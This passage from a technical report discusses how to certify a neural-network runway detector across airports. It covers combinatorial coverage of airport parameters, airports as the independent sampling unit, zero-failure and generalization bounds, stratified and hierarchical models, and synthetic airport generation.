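None of these methods can prove that a parameter list is sufficient, because the condition applies to every airport in the ODD, including those without images and those not yet built. One airport with unexplained errors is enough to show that the list is insufficient. Finding no such airport supports the list only to the extent that the tested airports differed in the features that matter. Comparing airports cannot detect the effect of a factor that is the same at all of them. For example, if every airport in the data has heavy tire marks, the error rates cannot show how the system performs on a clean runway.

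When a search finds a missing factor, the applicant can add it to the parameters or retrain the detector so that it no longer depends on that factor. Retraining keeps the ODD simple, but the new network may have other dependencies, so the applicant has to search again. A new parameter is useful only if someone can find out its value before a flight, which is harder for tire marks than for runway width. Adding a parameter also increases the number of combinations that need data. Three levels of tire marks would increase the example domain from 864 cells to 2,592.

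## Covering combinations of airport parameters

A dataset can include concrete runways and desert airports but no concrete runway in a desert. EASA's means of compliance call for test data that cover the whole ODD and for evaluation on all pairs of its parameters. An applicant with a parameterized ODD therefore has to decide which combinations need airports and what to do about combinations that have none.

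### Why covering each value is not enough

The contrast between a runway and the land around it shows the problem. With the reflectances assumed earlier for asphalt, concrete and desert sand, and 20% for grass, the contrasts are:

| | Grassland | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Concrete | 0.27 | 0.07 |

A dataset that lacks only concrete runways in the desert still includes both surfaces and both kinds of land. In grassland, changing from asphalt to concrete lowers the contrast by only 0.06. If the change had the same effect in the desert, concrete there would have a contrast of 0.54, about eight times the true value. The effect of one parameter depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. A detector that needs a contrast of at least 0.2 would pass tests on the other three combinations and fail on concrete in the desert.

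The example domain has 21 values (4 + 3 + 3 + 8 + 3). Eight runway ends are enough to include them all, since the longest list, surroundings, has eight entries. However, they would fill less than 1% of the cells.

### The coverage ratio in the FAA-sponsored project

Balduzzi and colleagues measure combinations with a coverage ratio. They take m continuous parameters and divide each into n equal intervals, then combine these with the values of p discrete parameters, D₁ to Dₚ. The number of boxes is

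N = nᵐ × |D₁| × |D₂| × … × |Dₚ|

where |D₁| is the number of values that D₁ can have. The coverage ratio is the share of the N boxes that contain at least one data point.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the ratio only for the aircraft's position, using the training and validation images together. With one interval per parameter, there is only one box, so coverage is always complete. With ten intervals, there were 1,000 boxes, and about 700 contained images. A coverage ratio therefore means little unless the developer also states the size of the boxes. They said the empty boxes were flight positions where danger made data hard to collect.

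For airport parameters, they plotted runway width against length and separately counted the images with each type of background. The runways varied widely in size, but none were very long and narrow, which they expected because few such runways exist. They concluded that they still needed data for runways wider than 50 m and for desert backgrounds. They say the data were not complete enough, as one would expect from a project of that size.

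The developers counted backgrounds separately from runway sizes, so the results don't show which sizes appear against which terrain. They could fill the gaps for wide runways and deserts by adding a 60 m wide runway in farmland and a 30 m wide one in a desert, and still have no wide desert runway. An image could also count toward several backgrounds, such as plain and water around Florida airfields. To use backgrounds in a coverage ratio, the developers would need either a rule for choosing one background per image or a separate category for each mixture.

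Applying the same ratio to runway width and length, with ten intervals each, would give 100 boxes. The project's data came from 14 airports, which could fill at most 14 boxes if each had one runway. More images of the same runways wouldn't fill more boxes. For example, the team recorded 25 approaches to a single runway at Sebastian, Florida. At 90 seconds per approach and six images a second, that is about 13,500 images, all showing the same runway width, length and surface. Further approaches there could improve the coverage of aircraft positions, but not of airport parameters.

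### Pairs, triples and whole cells

LARD v2 has 260 airports. If each falls in one of the example domain's 864 cells, at least 604 cells (70%) are empty. Filling every cell would take about 6,300 airports on average if each airport were equally likely to fall in any cell, which is more than the number of public-use airports in the United States. Real airports are far from evenly spread across the cells, so the number needed would be higher still.

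A less demanding target is to cover smaller combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset:

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations present) / (valid t-way combinations)

Each combination takes its values from t different parameters. With t = 2, for example, "concrete, desert" is one combination, whatever the markings, lighting and slope. Developers have to divide continuous parameters into intervals first. In the example domain, the numbers are:

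| Combinations | Number to cover | Minimum number of runway ends |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 21 | 8 |
| Pairs | 167 | 32 |
| Triples | 639 | 96 |
| Four values | 1,188 | 288 |
| Whole cells | 864 | 864 |

Covering every pair of parameter values takes at least 32 runway ends, because there are 4 × 8 = 32 pairs of marking scheme and surroundings and each runway end has only one of them. Each runway end also has one value for every other parameter, so it covers ten pairs in all, and a careful choice of 32 cells covers all 167 pairs. The developer then needs a real runway in each chosen cell or in a suitable substitute.

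A dataset can include many airports but few combinations of parameters. Suppose all 260 airports had threshold stripes and aiming-point markings, edge and approach lights, and slopes near 3°, as many major airports do. They would differ only in surface and surroundings, so they could fill at most 24 cells and cover at most 60 of the 167 pairs. Adding a few small airfields with other markings and lighting would increase coverage more than adding another hundred major airports like these.

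The same method can help assess an unseen airport. *Systematic Training and Testing* compares sets of combinations, whereas statistical methods would compare probability distributions. An applicant could therefore list the ten pairs at a new airport and check which are missing from the data. If "concrete, desert" is missing, the applicant knows to test that pair. But finding all ten pairs shows only that each appeared somewhere in the data, perhaps at ten different airports.

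### What software faults imply for neural networks

The usual reason for covering only small combinations of parameters comes from evidence about conventional software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in products such as medical devices and web browsers, and found that one or two parameters triggered most of them. None of the failures they studied needed more than six.

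This makes sense for handwritten code, because programmers usually write conditions on only a few variables at a time. For example, if a mistake takes effect only when the runway is concrete and its lights are on, one test with both values has a good chance of revealing it, whatever the surroundings. These results are therefore relevant to the ordinary software in a runway perception system, such as the code that crops the image or calculates the aircraft's position.

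A neural network has no such conditions for a tester to trigger. It receives pixels, so a tester can change "asphalt" to "concrete" and leave everything else unchanged only by editing the image. Whether the network fails on concrete in a desert may also depend on the sun, the age of the surface and the distance. It may succeed at one airport and fail at another with the same five parameter values, whereas conventional code normally gives the same output for the same inputs.

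The software results therefore don't show how large t must be for a runway detector. Research on neural networks doesn't show this either, since many studies of combinatorial coverage use MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Covering pairs is still a sensible minimum, because the contrast example shows that two parameters can together cause a failure. Covering triples would need at least three times as many runway ends, and there is no evidence that this would be enough.

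### A method for reducing and testing the combinations

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method for showing EASA that coverage is complete. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They read EASA's guidance as requiring complete coverage, which is stricter than its actual wording. Their method has five steps:

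1. Group related parameters. A developer might combine the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, then check that this hasn't hidden a difference that matters for safety.
2. Analyze how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, while the developer has to estimate others from data.
3. Define constraints that remove combinations which are provably unreachable or not critical to safety. Removing combinations that are merely unlikely requires the certification authority's agreement.
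4. Divide each parameter into intervals, or bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count how many of the remaining combinations contain at least one data point. Coverage is sufficient only if all of them do. Otherwise, the developer turns the missing combinations into new tests and repeats the count.

They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has five variables: the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 bins), each aircraft's vertical speed (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 values). These give 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by using one bin for the previous advisory and one for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was fixed in their scenarios.

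They then applied two constraints. The first removes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. If the own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute and a near collision means coming within 100 feet, the largest relevant difference after τ seconds is

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, any difference above about 633 feet is irrelevant. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints reduced the number of combinations by about 60%, to 76,416.

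Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Coverage had been 3.36% before the constraints, but the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the combinations the data had covered. Stefani and colleagues had not collected the data with coverage in mind, and they value the result mainly as a list of what to test next.

The larger reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, depends on the choice of scenarios as well as on physics. Holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed leaves out encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft. An airport applicant could make a similar reduction by testing only runways with approach lights and treating lighting as a single value, but this would be sound only if the ODD also required approach lights.

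### Applying the method to airports

Stefani and colleagues limit their method to parameters that are continuous or that developers can put on a meaningful scale, such as times of day converted into levels of light. Purely categorical parameters need separate treatment, and these include much of what distinguishes airports, such as marking schemes and surroundings, which have no natural order. Approach slope is continuous, and lighting can be ordered from none to full. Surface could be converted to brightness, although a runway with concrete ends has two brightness values.

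Counting occupied cells works just as well for categories, such as types of surroundings, but it is harder to reason from one category to another than from one number to another. After tests at 3° and 4°, a developer can argue that 3.5° lies between them, and can make the bins narrower to check. Tests with farmland and desert don't support a similar argument about forest, because forest does not lie between them. Surroundings also can't have edge cases as Kaakai and colleagues define them, because surroundings have no upper or lower limit.

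Grouping parameters partly solves this problem. An applicant could replace surface and surroundings with one measured parameter, contrast, and divide it into low, medium and high. This would replace 24 combinations with 3 levels and shrink the example domain from 864 cells to 108. But a forest and a town can have the same contrast, and only the town has long straight streets that a detector might mistake for a runway. The applicant would have to test for such differences before merging the parameters.

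Constraints also rule out fewer combinations for airports than for aircraft in flight, because few laws of physics connect one airport parameter with another. Mountain airports often have steep approaches, but some have 3° slopes. A rule requiring threshold stripes makes other marking schemes rarer, but some runways don't comply. Statistical dependencies like these don't reduce the number of combinations if every combination has to be covered, however unlikely, as Stefani and colleagues point out.

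The closest earlier proposal comes from ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace. According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA report proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. According to EASA's April 2023 summary, the project studied formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. Its test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use in ground maintenance.

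The demonstration used two categorical parameters, mission pattern and operating environment, so in this respect it is closer to the airport problem than VerticalCAS is. However, the researchers judged the result by looking at a plot of the distribution, which is easy with two or three categories but not feasible with 864 cells. They also did not specify how finely to divide the subspaces.

| Approach | What has to contain data | Minimum data in each | Demonstrated on |
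|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio (Balduzzi and colleagues) | Each box across all chosen parameters | One point | Aircraft position |
| t-way coverage | Each combination of t values | One point | Handwritten digits, in many studies |
| Stefani and colleagues | Each box left after grouping and constraints | One point | Collision avoidance |
| ForMuLA | Each subspace | A "sufficient" number, unspecified | Bearing missions and environments |

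Requiring more than one example per cell is an improvement only if the examples come from different airports. Otherwise, a thousand images of one runway would satisfy the requirement.

### Why a cell may be empty

Some combinations are impossible. The example domain has no clear instance, but a domain that included both runway width and the number of threshold stripes would. Sixteen stripes, each 1.8 m wide, total nearly 29 m and cannot fit across a 23 m runway. The applicant can remove such a combination from the count without weakening the case if geometry, and not just a marking standard, rules it out.

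Other cells contain real runways that the developer has not photographed. Balduzzi and colleagues had gaps of this type for desert backgrounds and for very long, narrow runways, of which "very few" exist. A landing on one of those few runways is inside the ODD if the runway's length and width are within the permitted ranges. The applicant can collect images for the missing combination or explicitly exclude it from the ODD. Rarity alone doesn't make an unsampled cell acceptable, but it may justify sampling other cells first.

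Some cells may also match no present airport, such as a concrete runway in a forest with a national marking variant, no lights and a 5° slope. Excluding such a cell does not restrict operators today. If the applicant leaves it in the ODD, construction, resurfacing or new paint could later place a runway in that cell, and the ODD would cover the runway without any test. Generated scenes could supply images for the cell, but it would remain to be shown whether those images are good evidence.

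An applicant needs a survey of existing runways to tell which of the 604 or more empty cells are combinations that weren't sampled and which are combinations that no airport has. A dataset of major airports can't show this, because the missing combinations may be common at small airports. Airport records usually give the surface, lighting and dimensions, but someone would have to check markings and surroundings in aerial photographs.

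An empty interval can also be harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues had gaps in their data for the sun higher than 70° above the horizon, but did not consider this a significant concern because the sun affects the camera in practically the same way at 70° and 90°. This is a good argument, and an applicant could use similar reasoning to merge airport categories, for example by showing that farmland and grassland look the same to the detector at every distance in the ODD.

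### From one airport in a cell to the next

In all of these counts, a cell is covered once it contains enough data, even if every image shows the same runway. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient", because an occupied cell shows that someone tested there but doesn't show that the model behaved correctly. They compare this with software testing, where a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. A data point in a cell meets at most the first of these conditions.

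Good results at one airport apply to the others in its cell only if the parameter list covers the airport differences that affect performance. Testing one airport per cell cannot check this, because a difference in error rates between two cells could come from the parameters or from something peculiar to either airport. Telling these apart requires testing at least two airports in some cells.

If only single values and pairs affect the error rate, an applicant can also use a statistical model to predict the rate in an empty cell from airports that share some of its values. For the example domain, such a model has 110 unknown numbers: 1 for the overall level, 16 for single values and 93 for pairs. The 32 runway ends that cover every pair are far too few to estimate them. Even with 260 well-spread airports, the predictions would still depend on combinations of three or more values having no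 effect of their own. The applicant could test this assumption by predicting the error rates at airports left out of the model.

In *MLEAP*, the executive summary of EASA's two-year project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues recommend using both the ODD and the trained model to assess data. The ODD indicates what data to collect, and the model's behavior then shows where the dataset needs adjusting. Applied to airports, this means the experts' initial cells can be revised. If two towns in the same cell give very different error rates, the applicant should find out why and perhaps split "town" into two categories.

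An applicant might have 40 runway ends available for testing, all at airports absent from training. It could use 32 to cover the pairs and the other 8 as second examples in cells already filled. Those 8 would not raise any coverage figure, but they would provide the only direct comparisons between airports that the parameters do not distinguish. Eight comparisons would set only a loose bound on how much such airports differ.

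## Airports as the sampling unit

Suppose an applicant tests a detector on 29,900 images of 260 airports, finds few errors, and wants to make a claim about its performance at other airports. The sampling unit, which is whatever counts as one independent observation, is the airport for this claim. The sample size is therefore much closer to 260 than to 29,900.

Images from one airport are not independent because they share that airport's particular features. If a detector misplaces the runway corners in one image because the threshold paint is worn, it will probably do so in other images of the same runway. After the first few images, more from the same airport usually add little new information, whereas an image from a new airport could reveal a problem that the earlier images did not.

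### Effective sample size

The overlap between images depends on how much of the variation in errors comes from differences between airports. Statisticians express this share as the intraclass correlation:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the airports' average errors, and σ_w² is the variance in error among images of the same airport. If ρ is 0, the detector has the same average error at every airport, and if ρ is 1, every image of an airport has the same error.

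With n airports and m images of each, the overall average error has a variance of (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n. Taking more images of each airport shrinks only the second term. The effective sample size is the number of fully independent images that would give the same variance:

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 260 airports with 115 images each, it is:

| Assumed ρ | Effective number of images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,900 |
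| 0.01 | 13,972 |
| 0.05 | 4,463 |
| 0.2 | 1,256 |
| 0.5 | 516 |
| 1 | 260 |

The example is close to LARD v2. Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 images of each runway end from each of five image sources. With about 980 runway ends, that makes roughly 30,000 images per source.

The value ρ = 0.2 is an assumption. It would apply, for example, to a detector that makes errors in 2% of images at nine out of ten airports and in 35% of images at the tenth. The applicant can estimate ρ from test results, but only from airports that were not used in training.

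As the number of images per airport (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is 1,300 for 260 airports and a ρ of 0.2. With 115 images per airport, or about 30,000 in total, it is already 1,256. LARD v2 has about 110,000 images because its developers rendered the same runways with several mapping services and flight simulators. The additional 80,000 images raise the effective sample size by only 32, to 1,288.

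Developers have several other ways to get more images without adding airports. Balduzzi and colleagues expanded their training set to about 100 million samples by altering existing images. They also calculate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six images a second but only 9 hours at 30, although they note that the faster rate yields less diversity. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) propose three cameras, on the nose and both wings, for a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centerline after touchdown. The extra cameras may protect against a dirty lens, but their images all show the same runway.

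If airports differed only because their parameters differ, ρ would fall to zero among airports with the same parameter values. The tests are supposed to establish this sufficiency condition, but an applicant who counts every image as independent assumes it in advance.

### How many airports could still fail

A failing airport is one inside the ODD where the detector's error rate, averaged over the permitted poses and weather, exceeds the applicant's limit p_max. If a share f of all airports fail, a random sample of N airports contains no failing airport with probability (1 − f)^N. The applicant can rule out any f for which this probability is below 5%. The largest share that remains possible is

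f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. For large N it is close to 3/N.

| Airports tested, with no failures | Share that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 14 (as many as Balduzzi and colleagues visited) | 19.3% |
| 27 (as in an Airbus dataset) | 10.5% |
| 130 (half of LARD v2) | 2.3% |
| 260 (all of LARD v2) | 1.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The table assumes that none of the airports was in the training data and that the applicant chose them at random. The formula does not include the number of images, so a thousand more images of each of the 130 airports would leave the bound at 2.3%.

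The number of images matters for deciding whether an individual airport fails. The same formula applies within an airport, so 115 independent images without an error show only that the error rate there is below 2.6%. If p_max is 1%, the applicant needs about 300 independent images of each airport, and successive images from one approach are not independent. If the tests detect only 80% of failing airports, the bound for 130 airports rises from 2.3% to 2.8%.

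If one of the 130 airports fails, the upper bound on the share of all airports that could be failing rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. An applicant who removed that airport and reported no failures among the other 129 would get back to 2.3%, but that figure would be wrong. For the same reason, an application would have to count the runway that Balduzzi and colleagues removed for its biased errors.

### When a strict target approaches a full count

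The bound so far treats the supply of airports as unlimited. In a fixed group of A airports, each one tested leaves fewer that could fail. If D of them fail, the number that the applicant must test to have a 95% chance of including at least one is approximately

N ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (A − (D − 1)/2)

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail, the applicant sets D to A/1,000.

| Airports in the ODD | Number to test | Share of the total |
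|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| 5,000 | about 2,250 | 45% |
| 10,000 | about 2,590 | 26% |
| 20,000 | about 2,780 | 14% |
| Unlimited | 2,995 | – |

As a rough estimate, the world has between 10,000 and 20,000 airports with a paved runway, depending on which private and military fields one includes. The finite-population correction therefore reduces the number of airports a worldwide applicant has to test by only a few hundred. The reduction is larger for an ODD covering 5,000 airports, about as many as the United States has for public use, but the applicant still has to test nearly half of the 5,000.

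The strictest target is that no airport fails. Then D is 1, and the applicant has to test 95% of the airports for 95% confidence. It could instead list the airports it has tested, and using parameters would add only the remaining 5%.

A looser target makes the case for using airport parameters instead of a list much stronger. To show that the detector fails at fewer than 1% of 10,000 airports, the applicant needs to sample about 294 of them, or 3%. Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how badly the detector performs at a failing airport and whether the pilot would notice.

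The correction also applies only to the fixed set of airports from which the applicant drew its sample. That sample could not include airports that open later, or existing airports as they look after repainting. A parameterized ODD admits both automatically, but the sample supports them only if they resemble the airports that existed when the applicant drew it.

Reaching the airports would be harder than labeling the images. Balduzzi and colleagues report that a trained person needs roughly 20 seconds to label one image. At that speed, labeling 115 images from each of 2,995 airports would take about 1,900 hours, or one person's working year. A crew that recorded approaches at five airports a day would need about 600 flying days, not counting delays for bad weather or travel between continents.

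### Failing airports and failed landings

Safety requirements usually limit how often a failure occurs in operation, for example per flight hour or per landing. The share of failing airports is a different quantity. If airport j handles a share w_j of all landings and the system gives wrong guidance on a fraction q_j of them, the rate per landing is

R = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_A q_A

Suppose the system fails at 100 of 10,000 airports, giving wrong guidance on one in five landings at each. If those airports handle 1% of all landings, the overall rate of wrong guidance is 1 in 500 landings. If they are small fields that together handle 0.01%, the rate is 1 in 50,000. In both cases, the system fails at 1% of airports.

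A low failure rate per landing can therefore hide airports where the system is nearly useless. A pilot based at one of them would face a one-in-five chance of wrong guidance on every landing there. A single failing airport could also account for most of the overall failure rate if it were the hub of the only airline using the system.

To estimate the rate per landing, the applicant should sample landings, so that busy airports are selected more often than quiet ones. To estimate the share of failing airports, the applicant should give every airport the same chance of selection. An applicant who claims that any airport with the right parameters is covered needs the second kind of sample, because the claim includes an airport with three landings a week.

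How strict either target must be depends on whether a pilot or the system itself acts on the guidance. In their hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues class wrong guidance without a warning as "major" if the system only advises a pilot, but as "catastrophic" if the system lands the aircraft by itself, because it could fly the aircraft into the ground. A regulator might therefore tolerate a share of failing airports in the advisory system that could be far too high in the autonomous one.

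### How LARD v2 selects its airports

The zero-failure bound requires a random sample of the airports in the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues did not draw one, nor did they need one to build a dataset and compare detection models. They took the 300 busiest airports, dropped 40 with poor satellite images, and split the remaining 260 airports in half, one half for training and the other for testing.

Splitting the data by airport kept a network from scoring well by memorizing the test airports, so it was the right way to measure performance at unfamiliar airports.

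The split makes the 130 test airports comparable to the 130 training airports, provided nothing about an airport influenced which half it went into. It can't make either half comparable to airports outside the 260. If a detector passed at all 130 test airports, the 2.3% bound would apply to busy airports with good satellite imagery. Small airfields had no chance of selection, so the test would put no statistical limit on how many of them the detector would fail at.

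The 40 excluded airports leave a smaller gap, but it may not be random. Image quality depends on local weather and on how often satellites and aircraft photograph a place, so the excluded airports could be mostly in certain regions. The developers also discarded images with badly degraded or missing runway markings. This was sensible when the satellite picture was at fault, but if any of those runways really had worn markings, discarding the images removed some of the cases a tester would most want to keep.

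The airport is a safer sampling unit than the runway end, because ends at the same airport share terrain, soil and often a paint crew, and both ends of one runway share pavement. Counting ends would make the sample look larger. Half of the 980 ends is 490, which would give a bound of 0.6%. Even airports are not fully independent when they lie in the same region or follow the same national marking rules.

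A score averaged over images also gives more weight to airports with more runways. With 30 images for each runway end, an airport with eight ends contributes four times as many images as an airport with two. A tester who wants to know what share of airports fail should calculate a result for each airport first and then count the airports that fail.

### What generalization bounds assume

EASA and Daedalean examined generalization bounds in two joint projects. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report on the second project, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that any performance guarantee requires the input data to fit the distribution identified during development. Balduzzi and colleagues, who apply the results of both projects, add that developers must sample the training, validation and test sets independently from that distribution.

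Assuming that the images are independent is separate from assuming that they have the right distribution. Ten thousand images of forty well-chosen airports might have the right mix of markings and terrain and still not be independent, because only forty airports were sampled and each appears in many images.

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that bounds based on a network's complexity, such as the VC bound, are too weak to use on their own. They cite one such bound that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that scored 65% on validation images. Galibert and colleagues list misunderstanding generalization bounds as a common pitfall, because some measures based on the size of a network's weights rank networks the wrong way round.

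Like EASA, Balduzzi and colleagues favor bounds based on a large test set. A standard example is Hoeffding's inequality. For errors between 0 and 1, the gap between the error in operation and the error in testing satisfies

G < √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If 130 test airports supply 115 images each and δ is 0.05, counting the 14,950 images as independent gives a gap of at most 1 percentage point. Averaging the errors at each airport and counting the 130 airports gives nearly 11. The second figure needs no assumption about how images of the same airport are related. It still requires the airports to be a random sample.

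### The guarantees in the FAA-sponsored project

The calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues concerns the runway extractor. They divided the error in each of its six outputs by the standard deviation that the network had stated for it. An accurate network with honest uncertainties would have normalized errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assuming that these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ, they bound the difference between the mean in operation and the mean in testing by

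ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities for the normal distribution. They cautiously took σ as 5 and set δ so that all their bounds together would hold with a probability above 1 − 10⁻⁷.

The project team had no test set, so they used the means from their validation images and assumed, "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)", that a million test images would give the same values. This gives an ε of 0.029, so for the height of the vanishing point, the observed mean of 0.088 gives a guaranteed range of 0.059 to 0.117.

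The n in this formula is the number of frames, so the calculation treats each frame as a separate draw from everything the system will meet. It would give the same 0.029 whether the million frames showed a thousand airports or a single runway. With other units, the same formula gives very different results:

| Unit treated as independent | n | ε, in stated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 1,000,000 | 0.029 |
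| About 3.3 seconds of flight | 50,000 | 0.13 |
| Airport | 14 | 7.7 |

The airport row is a worst case in which all frames from an airport have the same error, and it keeps the cautious σ of 5. But the bound would be too wide to be useful even with a much smaller σ.

The 3.3 seconds in the table is an approximate figure from the project's own data. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist from frame to frame as an integrated autocorrelation time, roughly the time before a new error counts as independent. It averaged between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds over the real approaches in the training set for the five quantities they list. A 90-second approach at six frames a second has 540 frames, but by this measure only about 26 to 33 independent errors.

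This correction does not account for differences between airports. The autocorrelation formula subtracts the average error over the approach, then measures how the remaining errors persist. If the network places the vanishing point ten pixels too high throughout an approach, the subtraction removes that offset. Errors could therefore look nearly independent after a few seconds even if every frame from that runway had the same large offset.

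Balduzzi and colleagues call the correlation significant and say that a complete analysis should investigate its source, include it in the calculations or use filters designed for it. Their simulation of the whole system drew a new error for each frame. The software that smooths the position estimates worked well in that simulation because independent errors largely cancel. The average of 18 independent errors varies about a quarter as much as a single error, but averaging does not reduce an offset shared by all 18. They note that the runway they had excluded would have caused a vertical offset in the calculated glide slope.

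They made the same assumption for the detector. If it misses the runway in 10% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, and the software drops a track after ten consecutive misses, the chance of losing the runway within five minutes is about 1.6 in 10 million. Suppose instead that the detector almost never misses the runway at 99 airports out of 100 but misses it in 60% of frames at the hundredth. Nearly every five-minute track at that airport would fail. With equal traffic at all airports, the overall chance of losing the runway would be about 1 in 100.

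Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and say a complete assessment would add correlations. They separate chance false detections from systematic ones, such as repeatedly detecting the same stretch of road as a runway, and expect a correctly followed development process to eliminate the systematic ones. The false detections in the Florida flights were systematic, and counting frames does least to limit that kind.

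They also argue that their validation data measure generalization to arbitrary runways, because the data include some unfamiliar ones. But combining the results lets good performance on familiar runways offset poor performance on unfamiliar ones, and a few unfamiliar runways chosen for convenience can't represent all the others. An applicant should report results on unfamiliar runways separately and use the number of those runways as the sample size.

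### Stratified sampling

An applicant can improve on a simple random sample by dividing the airports in the ODD into groups, or strata, and drawing at random within each. The strata could be based on traffic, region or marking scheme. Stratifying by traffic guarantees that the test includes some small airfields. The applicant can then weight each stratum by its true share of all airports.

The weights matter a great deal when the sample is lopsided. Suppose 90% of the airports in the ODD are small, but only 13 of the 130 tested airports are. If none of the 13 fails, up to 20.6% of small airports could fail, which is 18.5% of all airports in the ODD. The simple bound of 2.3% would be far too low.

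Dividing airports into strata doesn't reduce the number needed to make a separate claim about each stratum. If 130 airports are spread evenly over the eight kinds of surroundings in the example domain, each kind gets about 16, and up to 17% of the airports of any one kind could be failing. A separate bound for each of the 864 cells is not feasible.

The applicant needs a register of the airports in the ODD, with their parameter values, to draw a random sample. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend that a different team build the test set from the requirements, to check that the requirements define the operating space clearly. That team could also draw the sample of airports, so that the developers can't steer the test toward airports where they expect good results.

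### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model uses airports of every kind together. It can describe the error rate p_j at airport j as

ln(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = α + βx_j + u_j

Here x_j stands for the airport's parameter values, β for their effects, and u_j for whatever else is specific to that airport. Analysts usually assume that the u_j follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Adding a term for differences between approaches to the same airport can let the applicant use every image without counting each as a new airport.

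The most useful result is the estimate of τ, which measures how much airports differ after the model has accounted for their parameters. If the parameter list is sufficient and the model describes the effects correctly, τ is zero. If τ were 1 and the typical error rate for some set of values were 1%, one airport in twenty with those values would have an error rate above 5%, and one in a thousand would have a rate above 18%. A regulator can learn much more about an unseen airport from figures like these than from the average error.

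With few airports, the estimate of τ is imprecise. Even if the applicant knew the error rate at each of 14 airports perfectly, an estimate of 1 would be compatible with true values from about 0.7 to 1.6. If τ were 1.6, one airport in twenty would have an error rate above about 12%, compared with 5% if τ were 1.

The figure for one airport in a thousand also depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. A sample of 130 airports will probably contain none that extreme, so it can't show whether the assumption holds at that extreme. Failures with a specific cause, such as a bridged river that looks like a runway, may be rare and severe rather than follow the smooth tail of a normal distribution. The model can estimate performance for airports that fall between the kinds the applicant has tested, but observing failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 still takes thousands of airports.

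## What generated airports can show

Recording approaches at thousands of airports would take years, so developers also use computer-generated images, which they call synthetic data. The term covers three things.

- **Satellite renderings** show real airports. Software drapes photographs taken from above over a model of the terrain and calculates the view from a camera on the approach. Most of LARD v1 consists of these.
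- **Simulator airports** are real airports that designers have rebuilt for a flight simulator such as X-Plane, with modeled surfaces, markings and buildings.
- **Invented airports** correspond to no real place. A program produces them from parameter values.

Satellite renderings and simulator airports make it cheaper to get images of existing airports. Only invented airports can fill a cell that matches no existing runway, or put ten different airports in a cell that contains only one real airport.

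### How a program could invent an airport

Suppose a dataset contains no concrete runway in a desert with threshold stripes, edge lights and a 4° approach slope. A program could supply one in five steps:

1. **Draw the parameters.** The program takes the five values for the cell and picks everything else at random within limits, such as a width of 30 m, the age of the concrete and the amount of tire rubber on it.
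2. **Build the runway.** Rules from Annex 14 determine the markings, so a runway 30 m wide gets eight threshold stripes.
3. **Place terrain and objects.** The program lays out sand, hills, roads and buildings. It rejects any layout where two objects overlap or a hill blocks the approach.
4. **Render.** It puts a virtual camera at positions throughout the approach cone and calculates each image for a chosen sun position and visibility.
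5. **Label.** It already has the coordinates of the runway's four corners, so it projects them into each image by geometry. It also has to check whether anything hides a corner.

Labels for generated airports would be exact, which is hard to achieve with copies of real airports. When Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same airports with five tools, the same coordinates fell in slightly different places in each, and an error of a few meters made a label unusable. For each tool, they had to view every threshold from directly above, find its corners with a detector trained on 500 hand-labeled images, and convert their positions back into coordinates.

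Computing time would not be a serious obstacle. LARD v2 leaves at least 604 cells of the example domain empty. Placing one invented airport in each cell and rendering 30 images per airport would produce about 18,000 images. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on standard hardware to render roughly that many. Writing a program that produces believable airports would take much longer.

### Existing generators

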